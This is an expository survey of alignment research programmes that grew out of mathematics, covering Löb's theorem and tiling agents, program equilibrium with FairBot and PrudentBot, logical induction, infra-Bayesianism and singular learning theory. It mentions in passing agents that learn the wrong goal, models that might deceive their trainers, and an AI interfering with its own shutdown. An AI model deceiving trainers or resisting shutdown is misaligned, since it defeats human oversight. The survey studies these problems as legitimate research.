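# Alignment research programmes that began in mathematics, and how they were taken up

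## Five research programmes that began in mathematics

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want it to do. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses roughly this definition and traces the problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener warned in 1960 that anyone who relies on a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

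Most alignment research today consists of experiments on existing AI models. Five research programmes started from mathematics instead. One uses provability logic, the study of what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs, to analyse agents that reason about their successors or about each other. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning in a world too complicated for the learner to describe. Singular learning theory applies algebraic geometry to neural networks. Safeguarded AI, a British public programme, uses category theory to reason about systems made of many parts.

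### Training and the loss landscape

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The largest networks have trillions. The function is a stack of simple layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result. A language model is a network that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next.

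An algorithm called gradient descent sets the network's weights. Engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples, and the algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to all the weights to lower it. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Chat assistants are trained further, including by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward scores the model's actions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

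The loss can be pictured as height in a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight, and gradient descent as a walk downhill. Real networks have many best settings of the weights, rather than a single one at the bottom of a round bowl. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives a toy case with two weights, a and b, and a loss of a²b². The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the perfect settings form two crossing lines. A large network has vastly more settings that fit its training data perfectly, and they give different outputs for inputs outside the data.

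That disagreement is one source of alignment failures. Levine recounts an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right rather than to reach the coin, as became clear when the experimenters moved the coin. Both goals fit the original training data equally well. Most current alignment techniques, including fine-tuning on selected examples and training on human preferences, change the data a network learns from. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out, these techniques influence the network's internal structure only indirectly.

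### Agents, hypotheses and priors

The coin collector is an agent, a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Theorists often study agents that contain no neural network, and they usually start with the Bayesian agent. This agent begins with a set of hypotheses about how its environment might work and a prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. It then raises the probability of some hypotheses and lowers that of others as it makes observations.

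Gelb illustrates this with coin flips in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). Suppose the agent assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n flips, its probability for heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so seven heads in ten flips give 8/12, or two thirds. This estimate converges to the coin's bias if that bias is fixed. But if the flips alternate between heads and tails, the estimate converges to one half and the agent never learns the pattern, because none of its hypotheses contains it. The assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses is called realizability, and Vanessa Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism to do without it.

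Singular learning theory applies the same Bayesian vocabulary to a neural network by treating each setting of the weights as a hypothesis. A prior spreads probability over all the settings, and data shift that probability towards those with low loss. Gradient descent is a different procedure, however, and it is an open question whether it ends up at the settings that the Bayesian calculation favours.

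### Proving and measuring

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what idealised reasoning and acting systems would do. Much of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its results are typically theorems. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), for example, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues proved that certain programs with access to each other's source code will cooperate in a game where the classical analysis predicts that each will betray the other. The "programs" in the proof are formulas of arithmetic, and they choose what to do based on whether a proof of some statement exists, however long that proof might be. No experiment could overturn the theorem, but nothing follows from it about a language model until somebody shows that the model resembles those programs in the relevant way.

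Measurement, by contrast, starts with a network that already exists. Levine describes a case in which researchers trained small networks to add whole numbers modulo p, which is addition on a clock face with p hours. They then examined the weights and found that the networks had learned to do the sums with Fourier analysis, by treating numbers as rotations. A theorem establishes that this method gives correct answers, but the finding that trained networks use it is empirical and required examining them.

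How much this gap matters depends on what the theory is for. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separate two ambitions that people working on idealised agents have not always kept apart. The modest ambition is to build at least one advanced AI system whose behaviour its makers understand. The larger one is to predict the behaviour of any AI system, including one produced by a training process nobody understands. Researchers with the modest ambition can work from theorems alone for a long time, provided that somebody eventually builds the agent the theorems describe, but the larger ambition requires evidence that trained systems satisfy the theorems' assumptions.

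A few theorems have testable assumptions. Richens and Everitt, whose work lies outside the five programmes, proved one about agents that choose nearly optimally across a wide range of changes to their environment. They showed that anyone who knows such an agent's objective can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from its choices. An experimenter can check whether a given trained agent chooses nearly optimally across those changes.

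### Three senses of mathematical origin

"Began in mathematics" covers three different histories.

In both provability logic and singular learning theory, the central theorem already existed when alignment researchers found a use for it. For provability logic, it was Löb's theorem, from 1955. By that theorem, a theory such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true" only for sentences that it already proves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff encountered the theorem as an obstacle in a 2013 paper on tiling agents. In LessWrong's *Tiling agents*, an agent "tiles" when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. The original agent needs some reason to trust them, and Löb's theorem limits the trust it can get from proofs. A year later, Barasz and colleagues used the same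 theorem to prove their cooperation result.

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe created singular learning theory and has developed it for over two decades as a general theory of statistical learning. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland credits another mathematician, Daniel Murfet, with proposing its use for alignment. Hoogland and Murfet both helped write an early agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023).

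A theorem imported from mathematics is already proved, but its assumptions may not hold in the new setting. Most of Watanabe's results concern Bayesian learning, while engineers train networks by gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but point to experiments in which the theory has still been a useful guide.

Safeguarded AI, which David Dalrymple (known as davidad) designed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), adopted category theory as a language. Category theory describes mathematical objects through the maps between them and the ways those maps combine. This makes it a natural notation for compositional methods, which derive facts about a whole system from facts about its parts and how they are joined. The theory question in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* is how to widen the range of systems for which people can write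 formal models, state safety requirements and produce proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a grant to Nicola Gambino at the University of Manchester to develop profunctors (a categorical generalisation of relations) as a common semantics for the programme. No single theorem of category theory supports this work as Löb's theorem supports the work on cooperation, so category theory should be judged as a language, by whether it helps people build and check things more easily than they could without it.

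Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism are new mathematics developed for the problem. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked how confident one should be that, say, the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 before working it out. They treated degrees of belief as market prices and required that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk could make unlimited profits from them. This requirement is a weakened form of an old argument for ordinary probability theory, that a rational person's beliefs should not leave them open to a set of bets on which they are certain to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the requirement and called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

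In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as "a theory we came up with" for analysing reinforcement learning without realizability. The foundations appeared in 2020 in a series of posts that opens with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor). By their account, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel fleshed out the proofs and wrote the text. They built on imprecise probability, an existing field that uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

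Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism are closer to probability and learning theory than to pure mathematics such as algebraic geometry. Logical induction takes its sentences from logic, but the reasoning about them concerns betting and convergence. Kosoy published part of infra-Bayesianism in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, as an article on bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. An account of what pure mathematicians have done for alignment should therefore count both programmes separately, though the boundary is partly a matter of convention. Levine thinks that mathematics has marginalised itself by assigning cryptography, computational complexity and mathematical statistics to other disciplines, and hopes it will not do the same with AI safety.

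In the table provability logic has two rows, because two lines of work came out of it.

| Programme | Parent field | First alignment work | Originators | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | Provability logic | The 2013 tiling paper | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff | How can an agent trust the successors it creates to keep its goals? |
| Modal cooperation | Provability logic | Barasz and colleagues, 2014 | Six authors, using a proof by Vladimir Slepnev | When can programs that read each other's code cooperate without being exploitable? |
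| Logical induction | Logic and betting arguments | Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016 | Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors at MIRI | What probability should a reasoner give to a statement it has neither proved nor refuted? |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Measure theory and learning theory | Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020 | Vanessa Kosoy, Alexander Appel | How can an agent act well when the truth is not among its hypotheses? |
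| Singular learning theory | Algebraic geometry and Bayesian statistics | Hoogland and colleagues, 2023 (an early agenda) | Sumio Watanabe (theory), Daniel Murfet (use for alignment) | Which of the many solutions that fit the data does training find? |
| Compositional safety | Category theory | Safeguarded AI, 2024 | David Dalrymple | How can people prove things about a large system from facts about its parts? |

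### A scale of uptake

Uptake here means use of a programme's ideas by other people, and it comes in five levels.

1. Other alignment theorists build on the ideas. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, take up the question of the 2013 tiling paper for agents that reason with probabilities. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, lists tiling agents, logical induction and infra-Bayesianism in the tradition that a new research group means to continue.

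2. Academic theorists outside alignment use them. Rice and Manheim wrote in 2022 that no academic discipline had embraced or fully evaluated the work on idealised agents. A possible later case is *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), whose bibliography includes Kosoy's 2025 article. It also includes Kosoy's posts on alignment strategy, so the paper is at best a borderline example.

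3. Somebody writes a small working program. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple problems with finitely many outcomes. Their mentor on the project, Paul Rapoport, is also a co-author of *Understanding Trust*. The circle of people involved is small.

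4. Researchers use the ideas to measure trained networks. The originators usually do this first, on networks of their own choosing, so measurements by independent groups carry more weight. Singular learning theory is the clearest case. Researchers using estimators derived from it have picked out tens of thousands of candidate structures inside a language model with a billion weights.

5. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, uses the ideas to train or evaluate those models. For contrast, Arb Research, in a 2025 review of technical AI safety, put the staff who adjust models by optimising their outputs at more than 500 full-time equivalents, most of them at such companies.

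A programme can skip levels. Singular learning theory, for example, could reach level 4 even if nobody had written a toy program first. Grants and salaries do not count as uptake, since a funder can pay for years of work that nobody else uses. Level 5 is the hardest to observe from outside, because companies do not publish everything they do. A lack of public evidence is therefore a weaker sign that work is unused at level 5 than at level 2, where use leaves citations.

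The scale measures how widely work is used, not whether it is correct. Löb's theorem was as true in 1955 as it is now, and the proofs in *Logical Induction* hold whether or not anyone runs the algorithm. A widely used method can also rest on shaky assumptions. Arb Research lists several behind the mainstream approach of adjusting outputs, including that it will be hard for models to deceive their trainers without practice. The number of people who rely on that assumption is not evidence that it is true.

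Uptake can also be low for reasons unrelated to the quality of the mathematics. Diffractor and Vanessa warned readers that their posts could not be read in one sitting, because each concept depended on the ones before. In a note they later added at the top, they describe the notation as obsolete and refer newcomers to Gelb's introduction.

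## Löb's theorem and agents that must trust their successors

In their 2013 tiling paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs can approve building another agent like itself. Löb's theorem makes this difficult, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

### The theorem and its proof

The axioms of Peano Arithmetic are about whole numbers, but the theory can also express statements about its own proofs. Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number, so "p codes a proof of the sentence with code x" becomes a statement of arithmetic. The provability predicate is the formula "some number p codes a proof of the sentence with code x". Logicians write □A for the claim that A is provable in the theory.

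In 1952 Leon Henkin asked what can be concluded about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Three years later Martin Löb answered by proving, more generally, that if Peano Arithmetic proves □A → A ("if A is provable, then A"), it also proves A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the history and proof. Everything Peano Arithmetic proves is true of the whole numbers, so □A → A is true for every A, even when the theory cannot prove that implication.

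The proof uses three facts about provability, the derivability conditions. They hold for Peano Arithmetic and for the stronger theories that matter here. For such a theory T:

- Necessitation: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- Distribution: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Introspection: T proves □A → □□A.

It also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma, which supplies self-referential sentences. For any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence B that T proves equivalent to "B has this property".

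Now suppose that T proves □A → A.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence B for which T proves B ↔ (□B → A).
2. By necessitation, T proves □(B → (□B → A)).
3. By distribution, T proves □B → □(□B → A).
4. By distribution again, T proves □B → (□□B → □A).
5. By introspection, T proves □B → □□B.
6. Lines 4 and 5 together give □B → □A.
7. Line 6 and the supposition □A → A give □B → A.
8. The formula in line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1, so T proves B.
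9. By necessitation, T proves □B.
10. Lines 7 and 9 give A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is "0 = 1". Here □A → A amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and if T proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1.

### An agent that builds another agent

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined their work at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, according to the announcement of their draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. In their basic problem, an agent with a goal G and a theory T performs an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action leads to G.

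Suppose one available action is to build a successor with the same goal, the same theory and the same rule, but a faster search for proofs. The first agent knows the successor's design, so it can prove that if the successor ever performs an action c, then □(c → G), meaning that a proof exists in T that c leads to G. But the first agent needs c → G itself. The missing step, from "provably leads to G" to "leads to G", has the form □A → A. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that step only if T already proves that c leads to G.

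So the first agent would have to prove in advance that each action the successor might take is safe, which would leave little reason to build the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent to be able to trust a successor by reasoning about its general properties, even though the agent cannot predict the successor's choices. Demski and colleagues call this requirement the Vingean Principle.

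A designer also can't add the missing steps to T as axioms about its own proofs. If T proved □A → A for every sentence A, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. An agent using that theory could prove that any action is safe, whether or not it is.

The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent from giving general approval even to an exact copy of itself. This is worse than some safe successors having no proof of safety, which would be tolerable because a cautious agent would miss only a few good opportunities.

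The same difficulty can arise without any new agent. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that may act only after verifying a sentence A. Its assistant, which reasons in the same theory, reports having proved A. The machine still cannot act until it has checked the proof line by line, although it knows the check will succeed. In another case, the machine has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A is too long to write out.

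Letting the machine act on □A whenever it may act on A fixes both cases, but Weaver shows that other cases remain. The machine might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half. Or it might prove that each of A(0), A(1), A(2), ... is provable, but be unable to conclude that A(n) holds for every n. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some theory could always draw that last conclusion. Weaver proves that no consistent theory containing Peano Arithmetic can. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". The theory can prove that each A(n) is provable. Either n codes no such proof, which a finite check confirms, or it does, in which case the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. If the theory could then conclude that A(n) holds for all n, it would have proved its own consistency.

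### A chain of weaker theories

A theory can prove that a weaker theory is sound. Let T₀ be Peano Arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ together with every sentence of the form "if T₀ proves A, then A". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, because T₃ supplies the missing steps from "T₂ proves A" to A.

| Agent | Theory | Which theories it can prove consistent | Strongest successor it can approve |
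|---|---|---|---|
| First | T₃ | T₀, T₁, T₂ | One using T₂ |
| Second | T₂ | T₀, T₁ | One using T₁ |
| Third | T₁ | T₀ | One using T₀ |
| Fourth | T₀ | None of the four | None |

Each agent can prove less than the one before it. For example, the first agent can take an action whose safety depends on the consistency of T₂, but the second cannot. The line ends with the fourth agent, which has only Peano Arithmetic and cannot approve a successor that uses even that.

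A longer chain of theories delays the point at which it runs out but doesn't remove it. An agent could start with the union of all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and approve a successor that uses Tₙ for any n. But it must pick a particular n when it builds the successor, and the chain can then continue for only n more steps. Each agent can also prove less than the one that built it, which is the wrong direction for AI systems that are supposed to improve themselves.

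### Ways round the obstacle

Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism avoids the descent by putting a countdown into the goal. The theory gets a new symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. It also gets a restricted form of trust in its own proofs. If κ is greater than zero and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the same statement holds for κ − 1. The agent takes an action when it can prove that the action will cause no harm for κ steps.

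Suppose such an agent considers building a successor with the same theory and rule. The successor will act only if it can prove "no harm for κ steps". From such a proof, the first agent can infer only "no harm for κ − 1 steps", but building the successor takes one harmless step, which brings the total back to κ. If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove. The first agent can therefore approve the successor, which can approve another in the same way, and the theory never gets weaker. The theory's theorems hold for every whole number κ, so a proof of safety for κ steps covers any finite number of steps.

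This approach works only for some goals. An agent can pursue "no harm for κ steps" because the step it takes itself makes up for the one it loses in trusting its successor. A goal such as "the bridge is finished eventually" has no fixed number of steps to count down, so nothing makes up for the loss.

Goals of that kind also show why unlimited trust would be a mistake even if it were mathematically possible. In an endless line of agents that want somebody to press a button, each may leave the job to the next if it can prove that the button will be pressed. The first agent reasons that the second will either press the button or have a proof that somebody later will. If it trusts such proofs completely, it can leave the button alone. Every later agent can reason the same way, so nobody ever presses it. MIRI researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

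Weaver proposed a different repair, which adds a predicate for "assertible" to the theory, meaning roughly that a perfect rational justification exists. One may infer from A that A is assertible, but no general rule allows the reverse inference. The logic is intuitionistic, so one cannot assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. The theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then lets the agent act on "A is assertible" wherever it may act on A, which resolves all the cases of the machine and its assistant.

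Weaver proves that the theory never declares a false sentence of arithmetic assertible, provided that the original theory is sound. The agent still cannot prove that the original theory is sound, so whoever builds the agent has to believe it.

Delegating actions was harder than delegating proofs. Weaver's solution requires each agent to show that its action makes the goal "assertibly assertibly ... assertible", with the word repeated an unspecified number of times, and one time fewer for each successor. Since the repetitions must never run out, their number has to be larger than every ordinary whole number. The derivation seems to allow a line of agents in which each one only activates the next. Weaver called the solutions in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft clever but nonstandard in flavour, and thought this was probably unavoidable unless somebody fundamentally changed the problem.

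### Probabilistic reflection

One such change is to replace proof with probability. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz did this in a 2013 paper on the definability of truth. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their work as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive consistent theory can define truth for its own sentences. If a theory could do so, one could build a sentence equivalent to its own falsehood.

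The 2013 paper replaces the truth predicate with a function P that gives each sentence a probability, including sentences about P. P is meant to be right about its own values. For any sentence A and rational numbers a and b, if P(A) lies strictly between a and b, then P should give probability 1 to the statement "P(A) lies strictly between a and b". Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such a P exists.

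A sentence L that is equivalent to "P(L) is less than one half" shows how this avoids contradiction. If P(L) were below one half, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and hence to L. If P(L) were above one half, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and hence probability 0 to L. Both cases are contradictory, so P(L) must be exactly one half. P then assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(L) lies within any positive margin of one half, but only probability one half to the claim that P(L) is below one half.

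So P describes itself to any desired precision but not exactly. A larger limitation is that the theorem proves P exists without giving a way to compute it. The result was also about truth rather than agents. Christiano presented it at Harvard University's logic series on 15 October 2013, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), but nobody had yet used it to show that an agent would approve its successors.

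According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in the same year that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This is plausible because probabilistic readings of □A can violate the derivability conditions. If □A means "A has probability at least 0.99", distribution fails, because two premises with probability 0.99 guarantee only 0.98 for their conclusion. If □A means "A has probability exactly 1", necessitation fails under the 2013 scheme, because a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has probability below 1" gets probability 1, and P then assigns probability 1 to a false statement about its own value.

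### Whether real systems face the problem

AI developers choose a model's replacement by training and testing candidates, not by having the model search for proofs in Peano Arithmetic. A model that helps with this work relies on experiments and ordinary argument, as people do. People change their habits and hand work to colleagues without first proving that their own reasoning is sound. On this view, the Löbian obstacle applies only to a kind of agent that nobody is building. Armstrong's observation seems to confirm this, since the theorem no longer holds without certainty.

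The original case for proofs was that small risks of error add up over many rewrites. An AI system that rewrites itself a billion times, with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious error each time, would make about a thousand serious errors on average. Avoiding them requires more than ordinary confidence in each rewrite, and proof is the best-understood way to get it. The argument is sound, but it applies only to systems that make very many changes without outside correction, such as human developers testing each new model.

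A broader reply is that the obstacle exposes a problem about self-trust that has little to do with arithmetic. Ahrenbach (2024) develops this in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* for the logics that philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to model knowledge and belief. In S5, the most common logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and the counterparts of necessitation, distribution and introspection all hold for "the agent knows that". If the logic also allows self-referential sentences, Löb's proof applies and the agent knows every sentence, true or false. KD45, the usual logic of belief, leads to a similar contradiction because it assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach proposes two replacement systems that avoid the problem.

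Defenders of the standard logics can answer that these logics contain no such self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach replies that human beings can think about such sentences, and that many of these logics already include common knowledge, which is defined self-referentially (A is common knowledge when A is true and everybody knows that A is common knowledge). The point about human beings is fair, but the example is weaker, because logics with common knowledge are known to be consistent. Löb's proof needs a sentence that occurs in its own "if" clause, and common knowledge does not provide one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also urges caution about the comparison, because knowledge and formal provability obey different principles.

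How much the obstacle matters therefore depends on the goal of the research. Löb's theorem is a hard constraint on the design of a provably safe agent, but it has almost no bearing on trained systems unless they reason by proof. Rice and Manheim also describe the "deconfusion" argument that alignment will go better if people understand agency better, even if no exact theory results. This argument gives the strongest case for the tiling work, which challenged an assumption that would have been natural before 2013, that an agent which reasons correctly could at least endorse a copy of itself.

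### Trust without proofs

Demski and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with agents that maximise expected utility, which is the average value of the outcome weighted by the agent's probabilities. By their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two may be the same AI system at different times, or a human and an AI system. If the human is the one trusting the AI system, the question of when trust is justified becomes a version of the alignment problem. An AI system that trusts people in this sense would not prefer to interfere when they decide to shut it down.

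The agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent starts by choosing a complete policy, which specifies an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting itself, provided that results depend only on its outward behaviour. Their proof is short because every policy with self-modification has a counterpart that behaves identically without it. They find the theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation determines everything in advance, so no decision-maker ever has to trust another.

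In the other version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses each action separately when the time comes, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice and can't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself, so any tiling theorem for it has to assume that such cases don't arise.

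The main theorem does this and also assumes that each rewrite can change only one future response and cannot force further rewrites. It assumes that rewriting a response has the same value as already having the new response, and that the agent knows its later self will choose by the same rule. The agent then has nothing to gain from forcing a particular response, because it expects its later self to choose one that is at least as good. It reaches this conclusion without knowing what the later choice will be, as the Vingean Principle requires.

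The weakest point is an assumption that Demski and colleagues call Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent must not underestimate how good its best future action will be, though it need not know which action that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean Principle. A later working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, loosens the assumption. If the agent's estimate can be too low by up to ε, rewriting itself can look better by at most ε. The proof does not amplify the error, but an agent that faces the choice many times could make it each time.

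The agent must also assign probabilities to its own probabilities. The 2013 work on probabilistic reflection would make sense of these, but Demski and colleagues point out that it is not computationally feasible. They turn to logical induction, whose probabilities a computer can calculate in principle, and conjecture that a modified form of it would support a more realistic theorem. They describe their present results as sketches that are still far from offering practical advice.

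Gillen lists a project on trust and legitimacy, related to this paper, among the current work of a new team that includes Demski. Gillen thinks the team's research, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence.

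## Provability logic and programs that cooperate by reading each other's code

Löb's theorem makes it hard for agents that act only on proofs to trust each other, but it can also lead them to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues developed the result about cooperation at a MIRI workshop in April 2013.

### The prisoner's dilemma between programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the payoffs below, with the row player's payoff first.

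| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players meet only once, so neither has a reputation to protect. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

Now suppose each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but economists had described the basic example, now known as CliqueBot, in the 1980s. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate. A player who switches to any other program faces defection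 and gets at most 1. Tennenholtz showed that an equilibrium between programs of this kind can produce any payoffs the game allows, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on them.

CliqueBot is brittle, because one extra space in the code turns cooperation into defection. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the Carnegie Mellon University researcher describes a player who writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". This is CliqueBot's rule in different text, so the two programs defect against each other.

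An obvious repair is a program that runs its opponent's code and copies the opponent's move. But two such programs never finish when they play each other, because each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues used proofs instead. Their FairBot cooperates if Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise.

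Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves P, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. PA can prove this implication, □P → P, from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so both copies cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate, but most people expect them to defect, because each one's search for a proof seems to depend on the other's succeeding first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

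The argument also works when the programs differ. For two different versions of FairBot, let A be "version 1 cooperates with version 2" and B be "version 2 cooperates with version 1". PA proves □A → B and □B → A. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of "A and B". The two versions can be written in different programming languages and can even search for proofs in different formal theories, provided the theories have a strong enough common core.

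FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that the opponent will cooperate, and everything PA proves about whole numbers is true.

### PrudentBot and the logic GL

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn 3 instead of 2 at no risk. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost certainly won't, and note that nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives another reason to defect against CooperateBots. Exploiting them might drive them out of a population, which would leave fewer victims for DefectBots, programs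 that always defect.

PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, and PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent.

CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test, but FairBot passes it. FairBot defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot will cooperate. PA+1 can show that no such proof exists, but PA cannot, because it would then prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would no longer cooperate with a copy of itself.

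Barasz and colleagues worked out such matches in GL, the provability logic of Gödel and Löb. Its formulas combine □ with the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if". GL includes the distribution principle and the necessitation rule used in the proof of Löb's theorem, and has the theorem itself as an axiom: □(□A → A) → □A.

A formula of GL can be evaluated at a series of "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2, .... □A is true at a world if A is true at every lower world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so □A is true there for every A, even "0 = 1". World 0 represents the hypothetical case in which PA is inconsistent. PA+1 rules out world 0, and PA+2 rules out worlds 0 and 1. Since these theories are consistent, a program's real action is the one it takes at all sufficiently high worlds.

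FairBot's match with itself is easy to compute this way. FairBot cooperates at a world if it cooperates at every lower world. It therefore cooperates at world 0, which has no lower worlds, then at world 1, and so on.

When PrudentBot plays CooperateBot, the requirement that the opponent provably cooperates holds at every world. The outcome therefore depends on the DefectBot test, which in GL is □("if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot"). CooperateBot never defects, so the quoted statement is true only at worlds where PA is inconsistent.

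| World | Is PA consistent? | "If PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" | Is that statement true at all lower worlds? | PrudentBot's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | True | Yes, there are none | Cooperate |
| 1 | Yes | False | Yes, it is true at world 0 | Cooperate |
| 2 | Yes | False | No, it is false at world 1 | Defect |
| 3 and above | Yes | False | No | Defect |

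PrudentBot defects from world 2 upwards, so its real action is to defect. PA+2 proves this, but PA and PA+1 do not. A computer can fill in such tables without searching for proofs, and two of the paper's authors wrote a program that checks their results this way.

### What the theorems cover

Barasz and colleagues call FairBot and PrudentBot modal agents, meaning that each one's action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts against it and against certain simpler modal agents. They proved that if it is provable in Peano arithmetic that two opponents always act alike, a modal agent treats them alike. CliqueBot can treat such opponents differently, so it is not a modal agent.

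They also proved that PrudentBot has to consider how its opponent acts towards some third program, such as DefectBot. Suppose a modal agent considers only how its opponent acts towards it, and provably cooperates with FairBot. PA then proves that FairBot cooperates in return, so the agent cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and must cooperate with both.

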